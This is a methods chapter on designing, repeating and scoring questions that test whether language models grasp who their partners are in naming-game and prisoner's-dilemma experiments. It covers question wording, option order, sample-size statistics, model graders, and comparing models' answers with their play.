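Even here, the tester has to check each fact separately. The prompt doesn't give the total number of players. It mentions three parts, the first with four matches, so a reader could work out that there will be 12 partners if the other parts are the same length, but not that the program has 24 agents. The prompt also addresses the model as a UCLA undergraduate and calls its partner a "person", but the 24 agents were four copies each of six language models. The prompt's answer therefore matches the actual one on how often the partner changes, but not on whether the partner is human.

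## Writing the questions

The wording of a question can change a model's answer, even after the tester has settled what the correct answer is. Researchers have the most experience with *comprehension questions* about the rules, the history or the score, which a reader can answer by finding the information in the prompt or computing it from there. The game papers call asking such questions *meta-prompting*. Structural questions are newer, and wording them involves more choices.

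### Comprehension questions

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, wrote the questions that the naming-game researchers later adopted. They were studying the prisoner's dilemma, where any sequence of moves is a possible way to play, so they could not tell from the moves alone whether a model had misread the rules. Earlier researchers had asked models to explain their moves, but a model can invent an explanation afterwards, a problem that questions with known answers avoid.

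There are eight templates in three groups. The examples in the table use the sample prompt from the paper's appendix. In that prompt, players A and B have reached round 7, and the prompt includes rounds 2 to 6.

| Group | What the template asks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Lowest or highest payoff | The most A can get in one round | 5 |
| Rules | Permitted actions | What A may play | Cooperate or Defect |
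| Rules | Payoff for a pair of actions | A's points if A cooperates and B defects | 0 |
| Time | Current round | The round now being played | 7 |
| Time | Action in a given round | A's action in round 5 | Defect |
| Time | Points in a given round | B's points in round 4 | 5 |
| State | Number of times a player chose an action | How often B defected | 4 |
| State | A player's total | A's points so far | 7 |

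The last answer is correct only for the five rounds shown. A also played round 1, which is not in the prompt, so A's score for the whole game may be higher. Even a comprehension question can have different answers according to the prompt and the program.

The researchers tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in three 100-round games against a player who chose at random. In every round, they replaced the request for a move with the questions, covering every combination of player, action and earlier round. At round 100, the one template that asks about a player's action in a given round produces 198 questions (99 earlier rounds for each of two players). Accuracy was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0.

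Fontana and colleagues also used the questions to improve the prompt. An early version listed the rounds without totals, so Llama 2 had to add them up, and it did badly on both state templates. When the researchers put the totals in the prompt, its answers became nearly perfect because it only had to look up a number. Its counting had not improved, but the change served their purpose of making sure the model knew the state of the game when it moved.

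Flint Ashery and colleagues reused the templates for the naming game. They took eight agents from a completed run (five for Llama 3), restored the history that each agent had seen before each of its games, and asked every question that applied. This gave about 100 test interactions per model. Accuracy was nearly always above 0.8. The exception was Llama 2 when asked how often a player had chosen a letter, where it often counted for the wrong player or added both players' counts together. The naming-game prompt gives the score but no tally of letters, so this question still required counting.

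For the later study of group size, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Flint and colleagues instead generated 100 random histories per model. Accuracy was similar, and the models again did worst at counting. Random histories stay varied, unlike those replayed from late in a run, but they can include sequences that agents would rarely meet in play.

The eight templates don't cover who the other player is, whether it is the same one as before, or how many players there are. We can check whether a question tests structure by changing the matching and seeing whether the correct answer changes. In the naming game, the highest payoff is 100 points with either a fixed partner or a population of 24, and the letter played in round 3 is whatever the history lists. The correct answers to the other templates don't change either, so a model can answer every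 question correctly while being completely wrong about its partners.

The templates can encourage such a mistake. "How many times did Player 2 choose F?" implies that Player 2 is the same player throughout, and so does a question about Player 2's total. A tester who asks these questions before the structural question has already hinted several times that the partner is fixed.

### Open questions and fixed options

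An open structural question, such as "Who does Player 1 play with over the 100 rounds?", offers the model no answers to choose from. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) recommends open questions for simulated surveys, partly because a list of options can steer the respondent and because people give answers that the researcher hadn't thought of. The second reason is important here because Flint Ashery and colleagues made the models choose between a single player and a whole population, whereas an open answer could say that Player 1 meets one player at a time from a larger group.

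An open answer may be accurate without giving the tester the information they need. For example, a model can reply "Player 2" without saying whether Player 2 changes. Fixed options make the model address that question, and a program can score the result.

Yes-or-no questions can also hide a refusal. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) made models answer only yes or no, then analyzed only the rate of agreement, because a "no" might mean that the model declined to choose. A structural question therefore needs a "cannot tell" option.

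Listing "a whole population" among the options suggests to the model that a population is possible. This is a particular problem when a population is the correct answer and the prompt gives only indirect evidence of one, because a model that would not have given that answer unprompted can pick it from the list. Asking the open question in a separate copy of the prompt shows how much the list contributes.

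*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares wordings in which the user endorses an option with a control that only mentions that the option is among the choices. For a structural test, the tester could create a similar control by adding a sentence saying that some games of this kind have two players and others have large groups. If this changes the answers as much as a direct suggestion does, the change comes from the mere mention of a group.

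If the question asks for a number, it is better not to offer a list of answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated survey respondents gave more clustered answers when they chose from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 than when they could give any number in that range. The wording should also make clear whether to count Player 1. In a group of 24, Player 1 has 23 possible partners, and a model that answers "24" may have understood the game but included Player 1 in the count.

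### The order of the options

The 2025 reply always listed "a single player" first. The order is unlikely to explain why all the models chose that option, but also asking the question with the options reversed would have ruled out that explanation.

The order of the options can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. It calculated the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changed. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities.

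On questions they can answer, strong models usually give the same answer when the options are reordered. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law-school admission test changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' answers, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. But even a strong model may be unsure about a structural question, especially if the prompt doesn't describe the matching, so its answers may be less consistent there.

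The totals for each letter can conceal how often a model flips. Suppose a tester asks a two-option question about 100 different prompts, in both orders, and 60% of the answers are A. Perhaps 20 prompts flipped, and the model answered A both times on all of them. Or perhaps 40 flipped, 30 of them with A both times and 10 with B. The totals are the same, but the second model gave unreliable answers to twice as many prompts. Ok and colleagues show that, when every option appears equally often in every position,

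spread of all answers over the letters = flip rate × spread of the flipping answers over the letters,

where "spread" is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. In the example, 0.1 is either 0.2 × 0.5 or 0.4 × 0.25. The tester should therefore report the flip rate itself. A low flip rate doesn't make the answers correct, since a model can choose the same wrong option in every order.

The position of "cannot tell" among the options also affects the answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a social-bias test with an "unknown" option. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% in the other positions. Using one fixed order would have changed the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and "unknown" when only the position changed. A structural test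 may have only a few questions, so these switches matter more than the small average effect.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove order bias. It describes changing the order as the only workable remedy for company-hosted models that return only text.

### Hints in the wording

A question can also suggest its own answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, each with one checkable answer. They asked each question with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with a wrong one. All 14 models were most accurate when the suggested answer was correct and least accurate when it was wrong.

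The most influential wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong X, it lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. Part of this drop may come from models taking the question literally, because it asks what "we" think and the user has just told them. But attributing the wrong answer to an expert still lowered accuracy by 0.16. In a structural test, suggesting the correct answer makes the results just as unreliable, because a model that agrees with everything will pass.

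A leading question can make a model less likely to agree. Parikh gave 106 models personal decisions with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and varied how the question ended. 103 of the models agreed more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", by 27 percentage points on average. Many newer models agreed less often with "right?" than with a plain question. Compared with the plain question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?".

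Models said yes to the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the prompt also named Willow. Parikh attributes the drop to models declining to rank two options when the choice is a matter of taste. That explanation wouldn't apply to a question about a fact stated in the prompt, so the effect on a structural question is probably smaller.

A pair of opposite questions can reveal a model's tendency to agree with whatever it is asked. The tester can ask one copy of the model whether Player 1 has the same partner in every round, and another whether Player 1's partner changes between rounds. If both answer yes, neither answer is usable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses the same principle, keeping the facts constant and reversing the user's stated stance.

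Small words in a question can also hint at an answer, so it is safer to ask whom the model is playing "with" than "against". The 2025 reply used "against", although the naming game rewards cooperation. Flint Ashery and colleagues had noticed in their original study that agents sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to hurt the partner's score.

### "You" or "Player 1"

In the naming-game prompt, Flint and colleagues describe Player 1 in the third person, and the program plays whatever letter the model recommends. They say they made the model an outside observer to avoid triggering its safety training or reactions connected with its identity, either of which could bias its choices. Their 2026 prompt makes this role explicit with a sentence that begins "You are an observer".

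This arrangement conflicts with a later question about whom "you" are playing. An observer isn't playing with anyone, so the question was ambiguous for the models in the 2025 reply. The three answers printed in the reply suggest that the models took "you" to mean the person asking. Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1 all wrote that "you are playing against a single" player or opponent, and none wrote "I am". If so, the answers describe the questioner's place in the game and are not self-reports.

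The question should use the same grammatical person as the prompt. If the prompt describes Player 1 from outside, the tester should ask about Player 1's partners. A tester who wants to know how the model sees its own situation should write "You are Player 1" in the prompt and also ask for the moves in the second person. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma already addresses the model as a participant, so questions about that game can use "you". Running a game in both forms would show whether the change of person affects the moves, the answers or both.

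### When and where to ask

Both 2025 experiments put three questions in one message, and the models answered the structural question last. What a language model has already written influences what it writes next, so explaining a two-player theory could make it more likely to then answer "one player". Asking each question in a separate copy of the prompt removes this influence.

Copies also make it easier to ask questions during play. Asking human players about their partners mid-game might make them suspicious. With a model that keeps no memory between prompts, the tester can copy the game after any round, ask the question in the copy and continue the original undisturbed.

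The timing of a question determines what information the model can use to answer it. Before the first round, the model has only the description, and during play it also has a history. The end of a naming game is a poor time to ask because the history is then usually five identical matches, although a model that keeps the whole conversation can draw on everything that happened. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest studying how models update their view of the game as it unfolds. A direct way to do this would be to ask the same structural question after every round.

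If a model does keep the whole conversation, the tester should still ask questions in a copy of the conversation. Otherwise the question becomes part of what the model reads before its next move. Asking "Is your partner the same player each time?" could prompt the model to look for a change it would not otherwise have considered, and the tester would be measuring the effect of the question. The copy should keep the rules, the history and the model's settings, and change only the final request, as Fontana and colleagues did.

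### Answer first or reasoning first

In the naming game, the model gives its letter before its reason because Flint Ashery and colleagues wanted the choice to depend only on the prompt. If a model writes its reasoning first, that text influences its choice and may amplify its biases, which makes their source harder to find. The fixed format also lets a program extract the letter reliably. The prompt still tells the model to "think step by step before making a decision".

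Answering first is fine for a question that needs only a look-up, such as the number of points in round 3. A structural question about a mixed history may require the model to compare several rounds. A model that has to answer first could fail even though it is capable of the inference, so it is fairer to let it reason first. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. When Fontana and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt, Llama 2's answers to the comprehension questions did not improve.

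Newer *reasoning models* work through a problem before they give the final answer, so they may have reasoned at length even if the answer comes first in the visible reply. Parikh raised the output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens for such models because they were using up the smaller limit before they reached a yes or no. The tester should switch reasoning off where possible, or record that it was on.

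### A question set for the naming game

The following prompt describes a fixed partner and avoids the name "Player 2":

> Player 1 plays a game of 100 rounds with the same partner throughout. In each round, both players pick F or J without seeing each other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. In rounds 1 to 5, Player 1 picked F, F, F, F, F, and the partner picked J, J, J, J, F.

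The control prompt specifies a population by replacing the sentence about the partner with "Player 1 belongs to a group of 24 players. Before every round, a computer draws Player 1's partner at random from the other 23." Everything else, including the history, stays the same.

| Question | Correct answer, fixed partner | Correct answer, control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many points does each player get if one picks F and the other picks J? | −50 | −50 |
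| 2. In how many of the five rounds did the letters match? | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Who does Player 1 play with over the 100 rounds? | One partner, the same throughout | A partner drawn each round from 23 others |
| 4. Is Player 1's partner (A) the same player in every round, (B) drawn again before every round, or (C) impossible to tell from the description? | A | B |
| 5. Which letter should Player 1 pick in round 6? Would this change if the matching had been different from the start? | F; J with shuffled partners | J; F with a fixed partner |

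Questions 1 and 2 are comprehension questions, so their answers stay the same when the matching changes. Question 3 is the open structural question, and question 4 is the forced choice. In question 5, the tester should spell out the alternative. For the fixed-partner prompt, the alternative is that a computer had drawn the partner from a group of 24 before every round, including the first five. For the control, it is that the partner had been the same player all along.

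Question 5 uses the history of four Js and an F, for which the best letter depends on how players are paired. The tester can strengthen the case for the fixed-partner answer by adding to both prompts that players usually repeat a letter after a match. A model that always picks the most frequent letter will answer J in both cases, so the tester should check whether the answer changes between the two prompts.

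Each question goes into its own copy of the prompt. Question 4 needs three copies so that every option appears in every position, which makes seven copies for each prompt and 14 for the pair, before any repeats. The model can answer questions 1, 2 and 4 right away, but questions 3 and 5 should leave room for reasoning. The tester can create a third prompt by deleting the sentence about the partner. The best answer to question 4 is then "impossible to tell", unless the tester has given the model reason to treat the history as decisive.

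If a model gets questions 1 and 2 right but answers "the same player" to question 4 under both prompts, it has understood the points and the history, but its correct answer about the fixed partner was probably a default assumption. If it gets question 4 right under both prompts but answers question 3 with only "a partner", the open question was too vague, and the tester can add "and does this change between rounds?" To ask about the model's own situation, the tester replaces "Player 1" with "you" throughout the prompt and the questions and reruns the set.

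## Repeating the questions and scoring the answers

A language model asked the same question twice may change its wording or even its conclusion. Barrie and Törnberg therefore asked each of their models ten times, and Flint Ashery and colleagues asked theirs five times. Both teams then had to turn the free-text replies into counts.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the choice favors the likely tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

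pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model has to answer "one" or "many" and picks "one" 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it picks "one" 84% of the time. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so every repeat gives "one" and the tester can't see that "many" had a 30% probability at temperature 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior that the test measures.

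Fontana and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for their prisoner's dilemma games. Neither of the 2025 papers that questioned models about the naming game reports the temperature, which makes their results harder to interpret, because repeating a question at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time.

Repeating a prompt does not always produce identical answers. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) explain in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that the chips running a model do many calculations in parallel with limited precision, which creates small differences that can change the output when two options are nearly tied. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the same prompt was repeated at temperature 0, compared with 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many such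 differences are only in phrasing.

### What repeats measure

Repeating the exact same prompt under the same settings estimates how often a model gives each answer, but it does not show whether the answer would change if the prompt were reworded. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of variation. They gave four models factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, 17.2% of pairs from different wordings differed in correctness, compared with 6.6% of pairs from the same wording.

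Repeating a question does not show that the answer is true either, because a model that misreads the prompt the same way every time will give perfectly consistent answers.

For a forced choice between A, B and C, the tester can sometimes avoid repeating the question. If the model answers immediately and the software shows the probability of each letter, a single call gives the rates that many repeats would only estimate. Miller recommends this method where possible. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probabilities of the final letter then depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

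### How much unanimous answers prove

Suppose that a model answers "one player" with probability p each time and that the repeats are independent. The chance that all n repeats give this answer is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Unanimous answers | Lower bound on the true rate | Other answers could still make up |
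|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 40 | 93% | 7% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Flint Ashery and colleagues had five answers from each model. For any one model, those repeats alone can't rule out that it would answer "a whole population" 45% of the time. That is unlikely, but the evidence against it is the prompt's plain description of two players.

Small samples often miss rare answers. If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time, five repeats will miss it 77% of the time. To rule out a minority of that size with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 unanimous repeats, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

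### Forty answers from eight models

The 93% bound holds for 40 independent draws from one model. It doesn't apply to the 40 pooled answers in the reply, because they are five draws from each of eight models, which may have different rates. If seven of the models always answered "one player" and the eighth did so only 55% of the time, all 40 answers would still agree in 5% of experiments.

The 93% figure applies to the average rate of these eight models on this exact prompt. With rates p₁ to p₈, the chance of 40 matching answers is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)⁵. For that chance to be at least 5%, the geometric mean of the rates must be at least 93%, and the ordinary average is never lower than the geometric mean.

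For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, however many times each was asked. The eight models were not a random sample, because they came from only three companies and models from one company share much of their training. If they had been, their agreement would show with 95% confidence that at least 69% of models usually answer this way (0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69).

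Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases, which *GYROval* applies to language models. When answers come in clusters of n, and answers in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of a model on the same programming task. If one model's repeated answers to the structural question were as strongly correlated, 40 of them would provide as much information as between 8 and 12 independent answers. We can't estimate the correlation from the 40 answers because they don't vary.

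### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester who can afford 240 calls to a model could send one prompt 240 times, or could spread the calls over several wordings and histories. Let W be the number of wordings, H the number of histories and R the number of repeats of each combination. If we ignore interactions between wordings and histories, the variance of the average result is

V = σ²(wording)/W + σ²(history)/H + σ²(repeat)/(W × H × R).

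Extra repeats reduce only the last term, which is already small when the total number of calls is large. Suppose that the three variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. The standard errors for 240 calls are then:

| Wordings | Histories | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 240 | 22 points |
| 8 | 1 | 30 | 20 points |
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 11 points |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 8 points |
| 8 | 30 | 1 | 5 points |

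The 240 repeats of one prompt give a very precise estimate for that prompt and a poor one for the question in general.

Studies of grading by language models show the same pattern. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) used simulated data in which models rated the politeness of written requests. Five repeats of one prompt on one model raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means no error. Four calls spread over two wordings and two models reached 0.88.

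In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found similar results with real data from a safety test. Using three wordings and three grading models cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single call per item. A much larger design, with eight repeats of everything, cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%. The choice of grading model mattered far more than the wording in that test. A structural test may well differ, so Messing's advice to run a small pilot first is sensible.

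The pilot should include some repeats, because without them the tester can't separate random variation from the effects of wording. Repeats are useful even when they agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives narrower confidence intervals when repeated runs on the same task vary little. To find out whether a model *ever* gives a certain answer to a particular prompt, the tester has to repeat that prompt.

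To describe particular models, the tester should run the whole design on each and report the results separately. The tester can average over models to support a claim about models in general, but the average will be very uncertain if there are only a handful of them. *GYROval* reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, significance tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

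### Questions that share a game

Answers about the same game are not independent, because they draw on the same history. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, the template about a player's action in a given round produces 9,900 questions over a game of 100 rounds, so three games give 29,700 answers. If 90% of them are correct, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of only ±0.3 percentage points.

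Suppose that the accuracy was 80% in one game, 90% in another and 100% in the third. With the game as the unit, the average is still 90%, but the standard error is 5.8 points and the interval is about ±25 points, which is too wide to be useful. Playing more games and asking fewer questions in each would narrow it. Thirty games with the same spread would give an interval of about ±4 points. Fontana and colleagues describe three games for their comprehension questions, but in the caption of their accuracy chart they attribute the intervals to 100 games, so readers can't tell what the intervals cover.

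Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error in a reading test with many questions about each passage.

In the naming game, the agents' histories also depend on one another. Flint Ashery and colleagues took the histories for their comprehension questions from up to eight agents in one completed run. Those agents had been playing with one another, so their histories reflect the same spread of names through the group. A structural test that uses such histories therefore has only one independent observation per run. The 100 randomly generated histories in the 2026 follow-up avoid this problem.

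Shared histories help the tester compare two prompts. If the fixed-partner prompt and the population prompt use the same histories, the tester can calculate the difference for each history and then average the differences. An unusually confusing history affects the results for both prompts, so its effect partly cancels out. When the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the comparison has half the variance it would have with separate histories.

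### How Barrie and Törnberg scored their answers

Someone has to classify open answers before any of these statistics can be applied to them. Barrie and Törnberg used GPT-4.1 for this, instructing it to act as "an expert annotation assistant". It had to mark each answer yes or no on three points (the coordination game, the best move after a success, and convergence) and copy out a short passage to justify each mark. Barrie and Törnberg then checked all 420 marks, from 140 answers, by hand against the copied passages.

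The passages make checking quick and let others see the reason for a mark. But someone who reads only the passage will miss any qualification elsewhere in the answer. GPT-4.1 was also one of the 14 models tested, so it graded ten of its own answers.

The code for convergence, which tests for "a unique global equilibrium", has a more serious fault. An answer about only two players, such as the one printed from GPT-4.1, can satisfy it, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model predicted agreement across a population. Checking against the passages would not have revealed this.

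The word "unique" could cause the opposite error. In this game, every name that both players might settle on is an equilibrium, so a careful model might write that there are several equilibria and that chance decides between them. A strict grader would mark this correct answer as a "no". This may partly explain why the models scored worst on convergence.

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, offers a remedy for codes of this kind. The researcher splits the concept into parts, has the grader judge each part with a quotation, and combines the judgments by a stated rule. For convergence, the grader could answer two questions:

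1. Does the model predict that the players will settle on one action?
2. Which players does this include: the two in the description, a larger group, or is it unclear?

An answer counts as a prediction about a population only if the first mark is "yes" and the second is "a larger group". The printed answer from GPT-4.1 meets the first condition but not the second, because "both have a strong incentive" to continue refers to only two parties.

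The names of the codes also affect how graders apply them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort news reports of protests into categories such as "rally" and "march", but swapped the definitions between the labels. Mistral-7B followed the original meaning of the label 56% of the time and the supplied definition only 11%. This is a small, old model, and stronger graders may follow definitions better. Still, a grader may apply a code called "convergence" to any mention of convergence, so "whole group converges" would be a safer name.

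### Codes for structural answers

Each answer to the question of whom the model is playing with can receive one of four main codes. A separate mark shows whether the answer also contains a conditional remark.

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| One partner | The model describes the same other player throughout |
| Several partners | The model describes a changing partner but no larger group |
| Population | The model describes partners who come from a larger group |
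| Cannot tell | The model finds that the description doesn't settle the matter |
| Conditional remark (added to a main code) | The model explains what would be different under another arrangement |

The tester should put refusals, unfinished answers and answers too vague to classify in a separate "unusable" group and report how many there were. An answer such as "one partner if Player 2 is always the same agent, otherwise a population" counts as "cannot tell", with a note that it is conditional.

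Here is how the scheme applies to two of the answers that Flint Ashery and colleagues printed.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main code | One partner | One partner |
| Evidence | "a single opponent repeatedly" | "a single other player" |
| Conditional remark | Yes; a population would change the description | Yes; a population might change the payoffs |
| Evidence | "a different or random opponent each round" | "the frequency of choices in the population" |

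Both answers contain the word "population", so a program that searched for that word would misclassify them. Neither model wrote that a population would change the best strategy or the way the game converges, so the evidence for that finding in the reply must be in the answers the team posted online but did not print. Coding strategy and convergence separately would show how many of the 40 answers contained each claim.

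### How reliable models are as graders

With 40 short answers, two people can code everything, preferably without seeing which model wrote an answer or which version of the prompt the model received. Both should work from the full written instructions. If a model does the grading, the people checking it need the same instructions it had, as *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) recommends. Disagreements are worth reading before anyone blames the grader, because they can also come from instructions that leave a distinction unclear, as *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

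Larger tests may need a model to grade the answers, and the grader's consistency is poor evidence of its accuracy. The two small graders in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) repeated their own scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but their agreement with human ratings was limited.

A second model is not an independent check either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research proposals. The models agreed exactly with each other in 82% of cases, but with human judges in only 64% and 65%. The humans agreed with one another in only 44%, since the quality of a proposal is partly a matter of taste. Graders should do better at judging whether an answer describes one partner or many, but two models can still misunderstand it in the same way.

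Even a good grader can distort the count of a rare answer. Suppose that a grader recognizes 90% of the answers that describe a population (its *sensitivity*) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its *specificity*). If only 2% of the answers really describe a population, the grader will report 6.7%, and most of these will be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical testing:

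true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct share.

To estimate the two rates, the tester needs enough hand-coded answers of each kind. The 40 answers in the reply were not enough because none of them described a population. The tester could collect answers that describe one by using a control prompt that specifies a population.

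The hand-coded set should also include answers from every model in the test, because a grader's error rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the worse model look better.

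### What to publish

A report on a structural test should include every prompt in full, the temperature and other settings, the number of repeats, and whether the model could reason before answering. It should also give the exact version of each model and the dates of the test, as Kishore advises. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is not specific enough, since the two teams in the 2025 dispute used different versions under that name. The report should explain what its confidence intervals cover. Messing treats an interval that reflects only reruns as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

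The raw answers are the most valuable part, along with the coding instructions, the codes and the supporting quotations. Both teams in the dispute posted their models' answers online, so Flint Ashery and colleagues could check their critics' reading of the answers about convergence. Anyone who disagrees with a set of codes can likewise recode posted answers, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

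## Comparing a model's answers with its play

A model can answer a structural question correctly and still not use the answer when it chooses a move. To check for this, a tester can write two prompts that differ only in the sentence describing the matching. If the model understands that sentence and uses it, both its answers and its moves should change.

### Measuring a change in play

The comparison only works where the best move depends on the matching. In the naming game, one such history is the partner who picked J four times and then F, for which the better letter is F with a fixed partner and J with shuffled partners. The tester sends each prompt many times, asks for the next letter, and calculates

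change in play = share of F with a fixed partner − share of F with shuffled partners.

A fully adapted player scores 1, and a player that ignores the matching scores 0, whichever letter it prefers. A negative score means the moves changed in the wrong direction. If a model picks F 70% of the time with a fixed partner and 40% of the time with shuffled partners, it scores 0.3. The sentence about matching has affected its moves, although it still often picks the worse letter.

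Supplying the history is better than letting two games run. In a live game, one different move leads to a different reply, and the two histories diverge. The tester then can't tell whether the matching rule or the partner's behavior caused the difference in the model's play.

The prediction is less certain in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a stranger earns more, but a model may cooperate because it was trained to be considerate. The prompt must also make clear that only points matter before unchanged play can count as evidence that the model isn't using the rule.

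### Four possible results

In the table, "right" means that the model's answers are correct under both prompts.

| | Moves change as the matching requires | Moves do not change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | The model has probably read the rule and used it | The model has read the rule but doesn't use it, or is pursuing something other than points |
| Answers wrong | The rule affects the moves, but the question was unclear or the model can't report the rule | No sign that the model took in the rule |

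Even when a model answers correctly and adapts its play, some doubt remains about whether the two are connected. The model could have learned to associate "a new partner every round" with defection and, separately, to give that phrase as the answer to a question about partners. Repeating the test with a less familiar game would reduce this doubt. When the answers are right but the play doesn't change, the tester should first check whether the model had room to reason before moving, because answering a question in a paragraph is a different task from giving a move as a single letter.

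The 2025 dispute produced answers about the matching but no play to compare them with. In their prisoner's dilemma experiment, Gao and Raffo changed the matching and recorded the moves, but never asked the models about their partners.

### Five open models with fixed and shuffled partners

In October 2026, Gao and Raffo tested five small models that anyone can download: Falcon 7B Instruct from the Technology Innovation Institute, Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each model played 100 rounds per condition. The prompt called the actions Blue and Yellow and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma. It told the model to maximize its total points but described it as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". The model had to reply with one letter and no reasoning.

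The human figures come from the Brussels experiment. Gao and Raffo give exact cooperation rates for only three of the models.

| Player | Cooperation, fixed | Cooperation, shuffled | Points, fixed | Points, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Falcon | Above 87% | Above 87% | 293 | 285 |
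| Llama | Lower than shuffled | Higher than fixed | 240 | 233 |
| Phi | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |

People cooperated about half as often with shuffled partners as with a fixed partner. No model's cooperation fell nearly as much. Gemma's fell the most, by five points, while Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners. Gao and Raffo conclude that telling a model about its environment is not enough to reproduce the environment's effect on people. They describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to the human one, but Phi's 28% is half the human rate of 56.1% and much closer to the human rate with shuffled partners.

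The points reveal something about the other player. In this game, cooperating always costs a player one point, and a partner's cooperation is always worth three. A player who cooperates in A of 100 rounds, with a partner who cooperates in B of them, therefore earns

100 − A + 3B.

With a fixed partner, Phi cooperated in 28 rounds and scored 177. If B is the number of rounds in which the partner cooperated, then 177 = 100 − 28 + 3B, so B is 35. In the shuffled condition, Phi cooperated in 50 rounds and scored 248, so 248 = 100 − 50 + 3B and B is 66. Phi therefore cooperated more in the condition where its partner also cooperated much more.

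In the shuffled condition, Gao and Raffo changed the sentence about matching and also removed the record of what a particular opponent had done, and the other player was an agent without memory. With a fixed partner, Phi was given a history full of defections. Removing that history could have raised its cooperation even if the new rule had no effect.

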